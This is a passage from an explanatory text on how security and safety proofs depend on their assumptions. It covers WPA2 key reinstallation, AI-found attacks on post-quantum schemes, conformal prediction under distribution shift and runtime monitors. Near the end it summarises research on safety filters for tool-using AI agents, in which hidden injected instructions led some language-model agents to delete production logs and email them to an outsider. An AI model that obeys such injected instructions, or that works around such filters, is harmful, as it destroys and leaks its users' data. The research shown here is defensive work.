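In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could make a device install a key it was already using. Reinstalling the key resets a counter, and the encryption is secure only if the counter never repeats a value under the same key. If a value repeats, an eavesdropper may be able to decrypt some of the traffic.

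The attack does not contradict the 2005 proof, because the key stays secret and nobody impersonates anyone. The proof's model did not cover when or how often a device installs the key. The proofs for the encryption method assumed that the counter never repeats, but nobody had proved that the handshake ensures this. Users would hardly have noticed an attack, because networks routinely resend lost messages and the connection keeps working. Manufacturers could fix the problem with software updates. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a formal analysis of WPA2 that included key installation and the counters, and proved that the corrected protocol resists these attacks.

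### Key sizes as a margin

A hardness assumption can have a safety margin. Designers estimate how many operations the best known attack needs, then choose keys large enough that this number far exceeds what an attacker could perform. A better attack reduces the margin before it becomes practical.

HAWK, a candidate for a digital signature standard, lost much of its margin in July 2026. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the AI company describes an attack that its model found. The Hacker News (2026) gives the estimated costs:

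| Version | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The two larger versions are still impractical to attack. At a billion billion operations per second, 2¹⁰⁸ operations would take about ten million years. But CyberScoop reports that restoring the original security level would require doubling the key size, which by Anthropic's account would remove much of HAWK's appeal. According to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum's *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards*, HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June and withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the attack became public. HAWK had been open to scrutiny since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review.

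### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice problems, the family that includes LWE. The results affect two standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rely on Module-LWE, a structured version of LWE. In Module-LWE, 256 numbers determine each 256 by 256 block of the table A, which would otherwise contain 65,536 independent numbers. This makes keys smaller and computation faster.

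Cryptographers had assumed that this structure gave attackers no significant help. Anthropic's algorithm uses it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives the approximate running time on a quantum computer as

n^(poly(k) log n)

Here n is the size of each block, k is the number of blocks along a side of the table, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For fixed k, this grows much more slowly than an exponential function of n. For example, two hypothetical attacks, one taking 2^(n/4) operations and the other n^(log₂ n), would both take 2⁶⁴ operations at n = 256. At n = 1,024, the first would take 2²⁵⁶ operations and the second 2¹⁰⁰. Larger blocks would therefore add much less security against the second attack.

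The weakened assumption is that structured lattice problems become exponentially harder for quantum computers as n grows. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream systems based on either structured or unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA remained unbroken for two reasons. They keep n fixed at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing k, so the improvement for large n does not directly apply. The new attack also requires far more computation at these sizes than earlier ones. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for it to break the smallest versions. For now, the older attacks determine the security margin.

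The computer scientist Scott Aaronson at first took a harsher view, writing in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later addition in which Aaronson points out that the computation required is also exponential in a polynomial of k. The effect on encryption may therefore depend strongly on whether someone can reduce that exponential part. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break.

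Another assumption had failed completely a month earlier, with even less practical effect. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many theorems assume, holds that a basic problem in logic takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm merely tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. Those theorems have still lost their premise, because a claim about all sufficiently large inputs cannot be approximately true, though a claim that breaking one particular key takes at least 2¹²⁸ operations can survive the same discovery.

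### Preparing for a broken assumption

On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to speed up their planned move to those standards. CIRG also recommends continuing the move, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) warns people who already use the standards against hastily replacing keys or algorithms, because mistakes in doing so are a greater risk than the attack.

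CIRG advises users to choose the highest security level they can support, which increases the margin. It also encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. An attacker has to break both schemes to defeat a well-designed hybrid. CIRG also recommends building systems so that engineers can quickly replace a broken scheme. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls this crypto agility, which includes keeping the system secure and running during the change.

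Replacing a scheme only helps after someone reveals the problem. Anthropic told several members of CIRG about its results two weeks before publication, but a hostile discoverer could have kept them secret and read other people's messages unnoticed. A new scheme also doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Ryan says engineers have adopted ML-KEM faster than the signature standards because of the threat of future decryption.

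## Statistical guarantees when the data change

Some predictions, such as how long an ambulance will take to arrive, will sometimes be wrong, but a proof can establish a limit on how often. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and several collaborators developed in the early 2000s, gives such a limit for any predictive model, however poor. It assumes that new data resemble old data, which is often false for a deployed system.

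### How conformal prediction works

For example, a model might predict ambulance journey times, with a calibration set of 99 past journeys not used to train it. The aim is a prediction set that contains the true time with probability at least 90 per cent, or 1 − α with α = 0.1.

1. Give each calibration journey a score for how wrong the model was, such as the error in minutes.
2. Sort the n scores and pick the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With n = 99 this is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 6 minutes.
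3. For a new journey, include every time within 6 minutes of the model's prediction. If the model predicts 20 minutes, the prediction set runs from 14 to 26.

The new journey's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of landing in the first 90 places, in which case the set contains the true journey time. The probability that the set contains the true time is called coverage. A bad model makes the sets wide but does not reduce coverage. Coverage is an average over all journeys, so it could be 95 per cent on dry roads and 50 per cent on icy ones.

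The argument about ranks needs exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the data is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but real journeys may not be, because traffic grows over the years and a road closure delays many journeys in a row. Barber, Candès and colleagues give another example in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022). On election night, when a county reports its votes may depend on its size and time zone, which would make the early counties a poor guide to the late ones.

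### Bounding the lost coverage

The total variation distance δ between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

δ = max |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

If 2 per cent of calibration journeys but 7 per cent of new ones are on ice, δ is at least 0.05.

Let P be the distribution of the calibration data and Q that of a new, independent case. Once the calibration set has fixed the width of the interval, "the interval misses the true time" is an event like any other, so its probability differs by at most δ between P and Q. Therefore

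coverage ≥ 1 − α − δ

With δ = 0.05, a 90 per cent guarantee falls to 85 per cent, which is still useful. This bound covers a single prediction, but errors can build up when a system acts over many steps.

### Giving recent data more weight

Ordinary conformal prediction treats a journey from five years ago as no less relevant than yesterday's. Barber and colleagues give each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and give the new case a weight of 1. Each calibration case's share of the total is then

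w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)

The interval extends to the smallest score at which the calibration cases with that score or a lower one hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. If the cases are independent and δᵢ is the total variation distance between case i and the new case, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2(w̃₁δ₁ + … + w̃ₙδₙ)

The proof swaps the new case with each calibration case in turn and bounds how much each swap can change the score distribution. The factor of 2 appears because each swap moves two cases. The simpler bound is better when every δᵢ is the same, but weights help when some calibration cases are more relevant than others.

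Suppose the weights shrink by 1 per cent with each step into the past. If the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 per step, the loss is at most 2 percentage points. After a sudden change, the loss is at most 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300.

Barber and colleagues tested the method with a target of 90 per cent. The last column adds a model that is also fitted with more weight on the more relevant cases.

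| Data | Ordinary method | Weighted intervals | Weighted intervals and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no change | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Simulation, two sudden changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Simulation, gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Australian electricity transfers | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| US election, 2020 | 74.3% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

Shuffling the electricity data, which makes the order uninformative, raised the ordinary method's coverage to 89.9 per cent. This confirms that change over time had caused the loss. The election test used counties in the Eastern time zone for calibration and predicted the rest of the country, with more weight on counties whose populations had been similar in 2016. Weighting recovered about half of the lost coverage, or a little more.

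These averages are evidence that weighting works on such data, but they are much better than what the proven bound guarantees just after a sudden change.

### Rare failures

Now suppose the guaranteed failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent. With δ = 0.05, the limit rises to 5.1 per cent, which is 51 times the guaranteed rate. A better proof cannot remove this increase, because a shift of this size could fall entirely on cases where the prediction fails.

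The result is much better for a different uncertainty class, in which no event is more than three times as likely in the new data as in the calibration data. A miss is an event, so its probability at most triples, from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. Barber and colleagues prove a related bound for independent data. If a share ε of the calibration data is arbitrarily corrupted and the rest comes from the same distribution as the new case, the failure rate is at most α/(1 − ε). When ε is two thirds, this bound is 3α.

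| Promised failure rate | Limit if δ = 0.05 | Limit if no event becomes more than 3 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 30% |
| 1% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The choice of class changes the limit by a factor of two for common failures and by a factor of 17 for the rarest failures in the table. The ratio class allows shifts with a total variation distance of up to two thirds. But it excludes every kind of event that was impossible under the calibration distribution, so an engineer who relies on a ratio assumes that no such event will occur. If one new case in 10,000 is of an entirely new kind, δ may be only 0.0001, yet no finite ratio holds.

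Another class allows for small errors in every measurement. Rounding all the scores can raise the total variation distance to 1, even though no score changes much. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) therefore limits both how far every case may move and the share of cases that may change arbitrarily. The first limit affects only the width of the intervals, and the second lowers the coverage.

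Weighting also becomes difficult when failures must be rare. If weights shrink by 1 per cent per step, the new case always holds at least 1 per cent of the total weight. The calibration cases then never reach the 99.9 per cent needed for a 0.1 per cent failure rate, so the interval is infinitely wide. Even without weights, a finite interval at that rate needs at least 999 calibration cases.

### Why δ is hard to establish

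Data can easily show that δ is large, because one event whose frequency clearly differs between the two distributions is enough. The guarantee needs an upper limit on δ, which requires bounding the difference for every event, including those nobody thought to compare. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), estimating δ is impractical without knowing the probability densities of the two distributions.

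Concluding with 95 per cent confidence that even a single type of failure has a probability of at most 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 independent observations without that failure. Anyone with that many labelled cases from the new conditions could recalibrate on them and would not need δ.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* avoids δ by reweighting the calibration data according to how much more or less common each kind of input has become. Engineers can estimate these weights from the inputs alone. The method assumes that the estimate is accurate and that the probability of each outcome for a given input has not changed. Barber and colleagues need neither assumption, but they acknowledge that their bound is useful only to someone who already knows something about the data, such as that they drift slowly. As in robust control, the size of the class comes from knowledge of the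 system.

### Testing for change during operation

A monitor can also test exchangeability as the data arrive. For each new case, it calculates a p-value, the share of scores so far that are at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The monitor then places imaginary bets on the p-values, a process called a conformal test martingale. Suppose it starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 − p at each step. The multiplier averages 1 on exchangeable data, so the stake does not tend to grow. If the model starts making unusually large errors, the p-values fall and the stake rises. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would raise it from 1 to more than 100. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that the stake ever reaches c is at most 1/c, by a theorem called Ville's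 inequality. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives the example of an alarm set at 100, which has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever sounding falsely.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly these monitors react when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes in *WATCH*. When the probability of ever raising a false alarm was limited to 1 per cent, average delays on three datasets ranged from 115 to 192 observations. A method that tracked the miss rate directly took 475 to 813. Their own version adapts to mild changes in the inputs, which would otherwise cause unnecessary alarms. Early versions of their theorem omitted an assumption about how new data may depend on the order of past data. The corrected paper includes a counterexample with three observations.

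Older martingales can be very slow if the change comes late, because the stake dwindles during a long quiet period and has to recover first. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, give an example in which the delay almost certainly exceeds about 9 per cent of the time before the change. They solve this by starting a new bet at every step and dividing the initial stake among the bets. If the change comes after T observations, the delay is then roughly

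log T / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence of change each observation gives on average. They proved that no method with the same kind of false-alarm limit can do better for late changes, to a first approximation. In simulations with a 5 per cent limit, their method was up to about 350 times faster than the older one. It raised a false alarm in only 1 of 1,000 unchanged streams, each 2,000 observations long.

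The formula also shows roughly how hard rare failures are to monitor. Suppose the monitor records only whether each prediction failed, and the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 5.1 per cent after 10,000 observations. The formula gives a delay of about 60 observations, about three of them failures. If the rate rises only to 0.3 per cent, the delay is about 7,000 observations, about 21 of them failures. Monitoring the full scores may detect the change sooner, but either method requires someone to supply the true outcomes.

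### When the monitor's own assumptions fail

A monitor can also raise false alarms because its own assumptions are wrong. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines models that forecast 96 steps ahead. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 values they predict, so their errors rise and fall together even when nothing has changed. In a simulation designed to isolate this effect, the monitor should have raised false alarms in at most 3 of 60 runs on average. It did so in 2 or 3 runs when the forecasts shared no values, but in 58 or 59 when the forecasts overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast solved the problem in that simulation.

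They also found that when a model keeps learning, its monitor can miss a lasting change, because the model soon adapts and its errors return to normal. The change still showed clearly in the errors of the original model with its learning frozen. The X-15's adaptive gain had similarly kept pilots from noticing failed components.

The data may not be exchangeable even when the monitor raises no alarm. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) points out that some changes leave the p-values uniform, so no test based on them can detect the change. The average miss rate also stays the same, because a prediction misses when its p-value is at most α, and the probability of that doesn't change while the p-values are uniform. But the misses could shift from harmless cases to dangerous ones.

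### A language model with different settings

Exchangeability can fail even if the model and the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on tasks with a fixed list of possible answers. They varied quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, and temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over the answers. Operators often change these settings to save memory or adjust behaviour.

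Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and calibration has set the prediction set to include every answer with a probability of at least 0.25. The set contains the first two answers. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the same threshold now includes only the first. The smaller set looks more precise, but it leaves out the correct answer whenever the second answer is correct.

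On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, Doula and Mühlhäuser ran the models at low temperature and low precision with a coverage target of 90 per cent. When they calibrated with the same settings, coverage averaged 90.2 per cent. When they calibrated with the other 11 combinations of settings, it averaged 63.9 per cent, and with the worst combination for each model it averaged 50.8 per cent. Coverage fell much less on some other tasks, and some mismatches raised it, so an operator cannot predict the effect from the settings alone.

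An operator can easily detect this violation by comparing the settings used for calibration with those in use. If the settings may change without the operator noticing, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately for each combination and using the most cautious threshold. This restored the target coverage in nearly all their tests but made the prediction sets larger. The guarantee then covers an explicit uncertainty class of 12 combinations, and any other combination would need its own calibration.

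## Checking a proof's assumptions while the system runs

A runtime monitor is a component that checks whether an assumption still holds while the system operates. A simple one compares a language model's current settings with those used for calibration. Most assumptions are harder to check than a list of settings, and the system also needs a safe action to take when a check fails. Some methods derive the check from the proof itself, so engineers know exactly what a passed check establishes.

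### Turning a proof into a check

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method that turns a proof about a model into conditions on measurements. Their example is a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. A controller sets the net inflow f at least once every ε seconds. The outlet can drain at most 1 litre per second. In the model, the level changes at exactly the chosen rate, and the controller may choose any flow that satisfies

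−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

The tank then cannot overflow before the controller acts again, and a theorem prover confirms that the level always stays between 0 and m.

The real tank may behave differently, for instance because a valve sticks. ModelPlex therefore compares successive measurements. If the level was x₀ and is x₁ after t seconds at flow f, the change fits the model when

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x₀)/ε, x₁ = x₀ + ft, x₀ ≥ 0, x₁ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

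The limits on f check the controller, which may be an unverified program. The equation for x₁ checks the physics, with some slack in practice for effects the model neglects. The limit on t checks that the controller ran often enough. While all these conditions hold, the tank's behavior is consistent with the model, so the proof applies to the real run. A theorem prover derives the conditions in advance, so the running system only has to do simple arithmetic.

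Checking only that the level is between 0 and m would be easier, but that check fails only after the tank has overflowed. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 9 litres and ε is 2 seconds. The controller may choose an inflow of 0.5 litres per second. If a faulty valve lets in 0.8 instead, the level after one second is 9.8 litres rather than 9.5. The ModelPlex condition has already failed by then, while the level is still safe, and the tank would overflow within two seconds of the valve opening.

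Since the 1990s, engineers had used a design called Simplex, in which monitors switch between an unverified controller and a trusted one. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex, unlike Simplex, uses monitors that are proved correct and that check the whole model, including the physics.

### When the fallback can still help

If a check fails, the fallback takes over. For the tank, it could drain water at the maximum rate. A bad command is easy to handle because the monitor can replace it with a safe one before it reaches the valve. But the monitor can detect a departure from the assumed physics only through its effects. If the monitor in the example ran only every two seconds, it would not detect the faulty valve until the tank had overflowed.

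ModelPlex includes a prediction monitor for this reason. Engineers specify how far the real flow may differ from the chosen one, and the monitor permits only commands that stay safe under every such difference until the next check. If the valve can add up to 0.3 litres per second, the highest permitted inflow at 9 litres falls from 0.5 to 0.2, since (0.2 + 0.3) × 2 = 1 litre. The monitor therefore has its own uncertainty class, which is the range of differences the engineers specified. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that without a bound on the difference, the fallback can only reduce the risk, not guarantee safety.

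Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, add theorems about recovery. They prove that the fallback keeps the system safe after a bad command, provided that the plant follows the model. If the plant departs from the modeled physics, they prove only that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had started when the departure began. A real fallback starts later and has to control a plant that has just stopped behaving like the model, so safety depends on the margin that engineers built in.

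### Sensor error

A monitor receives measurements rather than true values. If each reading is within Δ of its true value, the controller must choose commands that are safe for every true value within Δ of the reading. The monitor checks only whether some possible true values could explain the readings. Mitsch and Platzer prove that this more lenient check is enough to preserve safety if the controller meets that requirement.

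But small discrepancies can add up. In their example, an aircraft has to avoid another that the model assumes is flying at constant speed. If each reading can be off by up to Δ = 0.1, two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2. A monitor that compares only successive readings would accept 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75, because neither step exceeds 0.2. But the first two readings together imply a true speed between 0.50 and 0.60, while the third implies at least 0.65, so no constant speed fits all three.

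More generally, after n steps the true value can drift by 2Δ(n + 1) from the model's prediction without an alarm. With Δ = 0.1 and ten steps, that is 2.2. To catch this drift earlier, the monitor can track the range of true values that fit the whole history and raise an alarm when that range is empty.

This still assumes that the sensor is never off by more than Δ. A speed sensor that always reads 0.5 too high gives consistent readings, so a check on the speed alone would miss the error. Engineers can reduce this risk by comparing several sensors.

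### Computing a margin before checking it

A monitor also needs a threshold for how large an error must be to matter. Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026), in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, calculate this threshold for controllers that a computer builds from a logical specification. The designer divides the plant's possible states into cells and works out where each command can lead from each cell. An algorithm then finds commands that meet the specification, which may require the plant to stay in a set of states (safety), reach the set eventually (reachability), reach it and then remain there (persistence) or keep returning to it (recurrence).

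For each cell and command, the margin is the largest disturbance that still leaves every possible next state inside the set the algorithm relied on. For example, suppose a robot moves along a line divided into one-metre cells, and the algorithm has found safe commands for every position between 2 and 5 m. One command takes the robot to somewhere between 3.2 and 3.6 m. An older method required the robot to land in the cell the model predicted, from 3 to 4 m, so it tolerated a disturbance of only 0.2 m. The new margin is 1.2 m, because the robot can safely land anywhere between 2 and 5 m.

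The controller stays the same, and the designer doesn't need to estimate disturbances in advance. Someone still has to check whether real disturbances are smaller than the margin, for example by comparing each measured state with the predicted one.

Robust safety filters assume a bound on the disturbances instead. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares two such filters on a simulated four-legged robot. One switches to a fallback whenever the worst permitted disturbance could make safety impossible to guarantee. The other makes the smallest change to each command that keeps the robot safe enough in the worst case. In 50 trials with adversarial disturbances, the robot stayed safe in 16 per cent without a filter, 38 per cent with the switching filter and 100 per cent with the other. Both filters would guarantee safety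 if they could measure exactly how safe each state is. The simulated robot used a learned approximation of this measure, so the 100 per cent result does not prove that the filter will always keep the robot safe.

### Certifying a margin from live data

Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, let a robot find out during operation how large a margin it needs. The robot has a safety score h, based on its distance from obstacles and its braking distance, which must not fall below zero. A filter adjusts its commands so that

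h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ)h(current state)

Here γ sets how quickly the score may fall, and c is the margin for errors in the prediction. A larger c is safer but makes the robot slower. The margin is large enough for one step if the real score is no more than c below the predicted score. The exceedance risk is the probability that the shortfall is larger than c.

The robot starts with a large margin, c_max, that engineers know to be safe, and tests whether smaller margins would be enough. For each candidate, it tries to refute the hypothesis that the exceedance risk is always at least α. It measures the evidence against this hypothesis with an e-value, a non-negative number calculated from the data. If the hypothesis is true, the e-value's expected value is at most 1, so the probability that it is 1/δ or more is at most δ.

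The e-value starts at 1, and after each step the robot multiplies it by

1 + λ(α − Z)

where Z is 1 if the shortfall exceeded the candidate margin and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the multiplier is 1.05 after a good step and 0.55 after a bad one. If the risk is exactly 0.1, the multiplier averages 1. With δ = 0.05 the robot needs an e-value of 20, which takes 62 good steps in a row, or 75 steps if one of them is bad. By Ville's inequality, the robot can check after every step and still has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever certifying a candidate whose risk was never below α.

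Tests that detect changes in data use similar bets, but they let a system continue until evidence of a problem builds up, whereas this method keeps the cautious margin until there is evidence that a smaller one is enough.

A certificate shows only that the risk was below α at some point during the test. In an example with simulated share prices, the method certified a limit of 2.3 per cent on daily losses, and the risk of a larger loss later rose above α again. The robot therefore also needs a bound d on how much the risk can have risen since the test. It calculates d from changes in its state and commands and from an assumed limit on how fast the disturbances change. It uses the smallest certified margin for which d is at most α₀ − α, where α₀ is the highest acceptable risk, and returns to c_max if no margin qualifies. If c_max is safe and d is a true upper bound, then

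P(the exceedance risk is at most α₀ at every step) ≥ 1 − δ

Trakas and colleagues simulated a robot in a maze 200 times for each method, with α₀ = 0.30. The certified results below are for α = 0.25 and δ = 0.20.

| Method | Average margin, as a share of c_max | Steps that broke the filter's condition | Runs in which the risk exceeded 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always c_max | 100% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 22% | 15.8% | 99.5% |
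| Quantile tracking | 50% | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Certified margin, simplest calculation of d | 97% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Certified margin, tightest calculation of d | 52% | 7.4% | 0% |

Adaptive conformal inference and quantile tracking adjust the margin to keep the long-run rate of exceedances near 30 per cent, so they don't try to limit the risk at every step. The robot finished in 51.3 seconds on average with the tightest calculation of d, compared with 54.4 seconds with c_max. The simplest calculation saved almost no time.

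A guarantee that allows a 30 per cent risk at each step is also weak over a whole journey. Violating the filter's condition does not necessarily cause a collision, but the proven upper bound on the probability of ever leaving the safe set reaches 100 per cent within five steps of the earliest possible certificate.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumed limit on how fast disturbances change. In the simulation, the researchers knew a correct limit. The method keeps a certificate as long as d stays small enough, even if later disturbances exceed the margin. If disturbances change faster than assumed, the robot may keep using a margin that its own data show to be too small.

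### A certificate for AI agents that use tools

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) applies similar methods to language models that call software tools, such as one that deletes files. It treats the language model as the controller and the software around it as the plant. A filter between them blocks certain calls. Operators often replace the language model, so the certificate has to cover any controller behind the filter.

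Engineers describe the situation with a short list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. Logs of earlier tasks show how often each call led from one combination of facts to another. The certificate depends on five assumptions, and the last column gives examples of how each could fail.

| Assumption | Meaning | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Markov property | Given the facts and the call, the rest of the transcript does not affect the probabilities of the outcomes | An earlier edit changes what a later call does, but no fact records the edit |
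| Irreversibility | After harm occurs, the state counts as unsafe for the rest of the task | The facts include a harm that the agent can undo and then forget |
| Safe stop | The agent can always halt and hand over to a person without causing harm | Halting leaves a payment half finished |
| Controller independence | A call has the same effect whichever model makes it | A website treats one model's requests differently |
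| Known outcomes | Engineers have listed every possible result of each call | An update gives a tool a new effect |

The calculation works backwards from the end of the task. Let V̄ₖ(s) be the bound on the risk when the facts are s and k calls remain. It is 1 if harm has occurred and 0 after a halt. Otherwise V̄₀(s) is 0, and

V̄ₖ(s) = the largest value of Σ q(s′)V̄ₖ₋₁(s′)

over all permitted calls and all outcome probabilities q that the logs do not rule out. With confidence 1 − δ, no controller behind the filter has a higher probability than V̄_T of causing harm within T calls.

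The allowance for limited data can be large. Suppose a call has two possible outcomes, and the harmful one never occurred in 4,000 logged uses. In a system with 96 combinations of facts and calls, a certificate at 95 per cent confidence still allows for a 3.2 per cent chance of harm per use. If the logs contain too few uses of the call, the certificate allows for a 100 per cent chance of harm, and a filter with a strict risk limit has to block the call.

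Baheri and Wei also calculate what happens if the Markov property holds only approximately. Suppose two transcripts with the same facts can give outcome probabilities whose differences, added up over all outcomes, total at most η. This sum is twice the total variation distance, so each call can move at most η/2 of probability towards harm. Over T calls,

risk ≤ V̄_T + Tη/2

For a task of 10 calls with a certified risk of 5 per cent, η = 0.01 raises the bound to 10 per cent, and η = 0.1 raises it to 55 per cent.

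It is hard to show that η is small enough. In a simulated file system, Baheri and Wei tested whether outcomes also depended on the previous state and found no significant effect. The largest difference they observed was 0.08, well within the range chance alone could produce. But if η were 0.08, the bound for 10 calls would rise by 40 percentage points. When they removed the predicate that records whether the agent has confirmation, the test detected the problem in 4 of the 7 cases it could check. They conclude that the test can show that a set of predicates is inadequate but can never certify that one is adequate.

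Baheri and Wei also compared filters in the file system, where the agent had to change a file after obtaining confirmation. The logs came from a competent scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. One filter treated the logged frequencies as exact and certified zero risk, yet an adversarial controller caused harm every time with that filter in place. Their own filter prevented all harm and forbade only 4.2 per cent of the combinations of facts and calls.

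They then put seven controllers behind this filter, six of them using small open-weight language models, and gave each 150 tasks. Some tasks included a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them to an outsider. The share of tasks that ended in harm ranged from 0 to 84.7 per cent across controllers without the filter, but none of the 1,050 tasks run with it ended in harm. One model also succeeded in more tasks with the filter, 38.7 per cent instead of 3.3, because once blocked, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

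The researchers built this environment themselves, so they could list every outcome. In ordinary software, a single unlisted effect of a permitted call would void the certificate, and a more capable agent might be more likely to find one.

### Unknown conditions and late alarms

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) argues that a monitor should report whether an assumption is established, violated or unknown. An assumption is unknown when the evidence for it is missing, out of date, ambiguous or from an unverified source. For example, a car's grip is unknown if the car has not braked hard recently. The X-15's ground controllers told Adams that he was in good shape when their telemetry was erratic, and they should have reported his status as unknown.

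The robot and the agent filter both treat unknown conditions as unsafe. The robot keeps its largest margin until it has enough evidence, and the filter blocks calls that could cause harm if the logs contain too few examples. This caution reduces performance even when nothing is wrong. Some assumptions, such as those about people's motives, may remain unknown however good the sensors are. Gopinath recommends supporting them with outside evidence or conservative bounds, or making a weaker safety claim. Organisations can also track indicators for some of these assumptions.

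Even an established assumption can fail immediately after a check. Suppose a safety margin of 1.0 unit then starts to shrink by 0.5 units per second. It is gone after 1.0/0.5 = 2.0 seconds. In the worst case, the system is safe only if

checking interval + decision time + time for the fallback to take effect < margin/rate of loss

| Checking interval | Decision time | Fallback time | Total response | Result |
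|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 1.8 s | 0.1 unit of margin remains |
| 1.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 2.3 s | The margin ran out 0.3 s earlier |

The faster system also fails if the margin shrinks at 0.6 units per second, because the margin is then gone after 1.67 seconds. A guarantee about the response must therefore also assume a limit on how fast the margin shrinks. As Gopinath points out, periodic checks cannot protect a system when an assumption can fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action. Statistical monitors are even slower. At ten observations per second, a test that needs 115 observations takes 11.5 seconds, so it suits only gradual changes.

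Software can sometimes avoid the gap between checking an assumption and acting on it by doing both in a single step that nothing can interrupt. A filter that examines every tool call comes close to this, but the facts it checked may still change before the call runs.

The fallback must also work without the assumption that failed. If a car detects that it has lost its grip, emergency braking is a poor fallback because it needs the same grip. Switching off a controller's adaptation when its signals carry too little information, as Åström advised, is a better fallback because fixed gains do not need that information. Gopinath warns that stopping or asking for approval is not always safe. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and an agent that waits for approval during a cyberattack may let the attack continue.

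## The Boeing 737 MAX and self-driving cars: assumptions in safety assessments

Airliner designers often rely on pilots to notice a failed system and correct it, so an aircraft safety assessment includes assumptions about how people behave under stress. Like a formal guarantee, the assessment holds only if its assumptions do. Boeing's assessment of one system on the 737 MAX relied on assumptions about pilots that proved false on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

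### From a failure to a hazard rating

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the ways each function can fail and rate how severe the effects would be. The rating determines how rare the failure must be. The limits below come from *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. Boeing used the same four ratings for the 737 MAX under an earlier version of the guidance.

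| Rating | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on the crew | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
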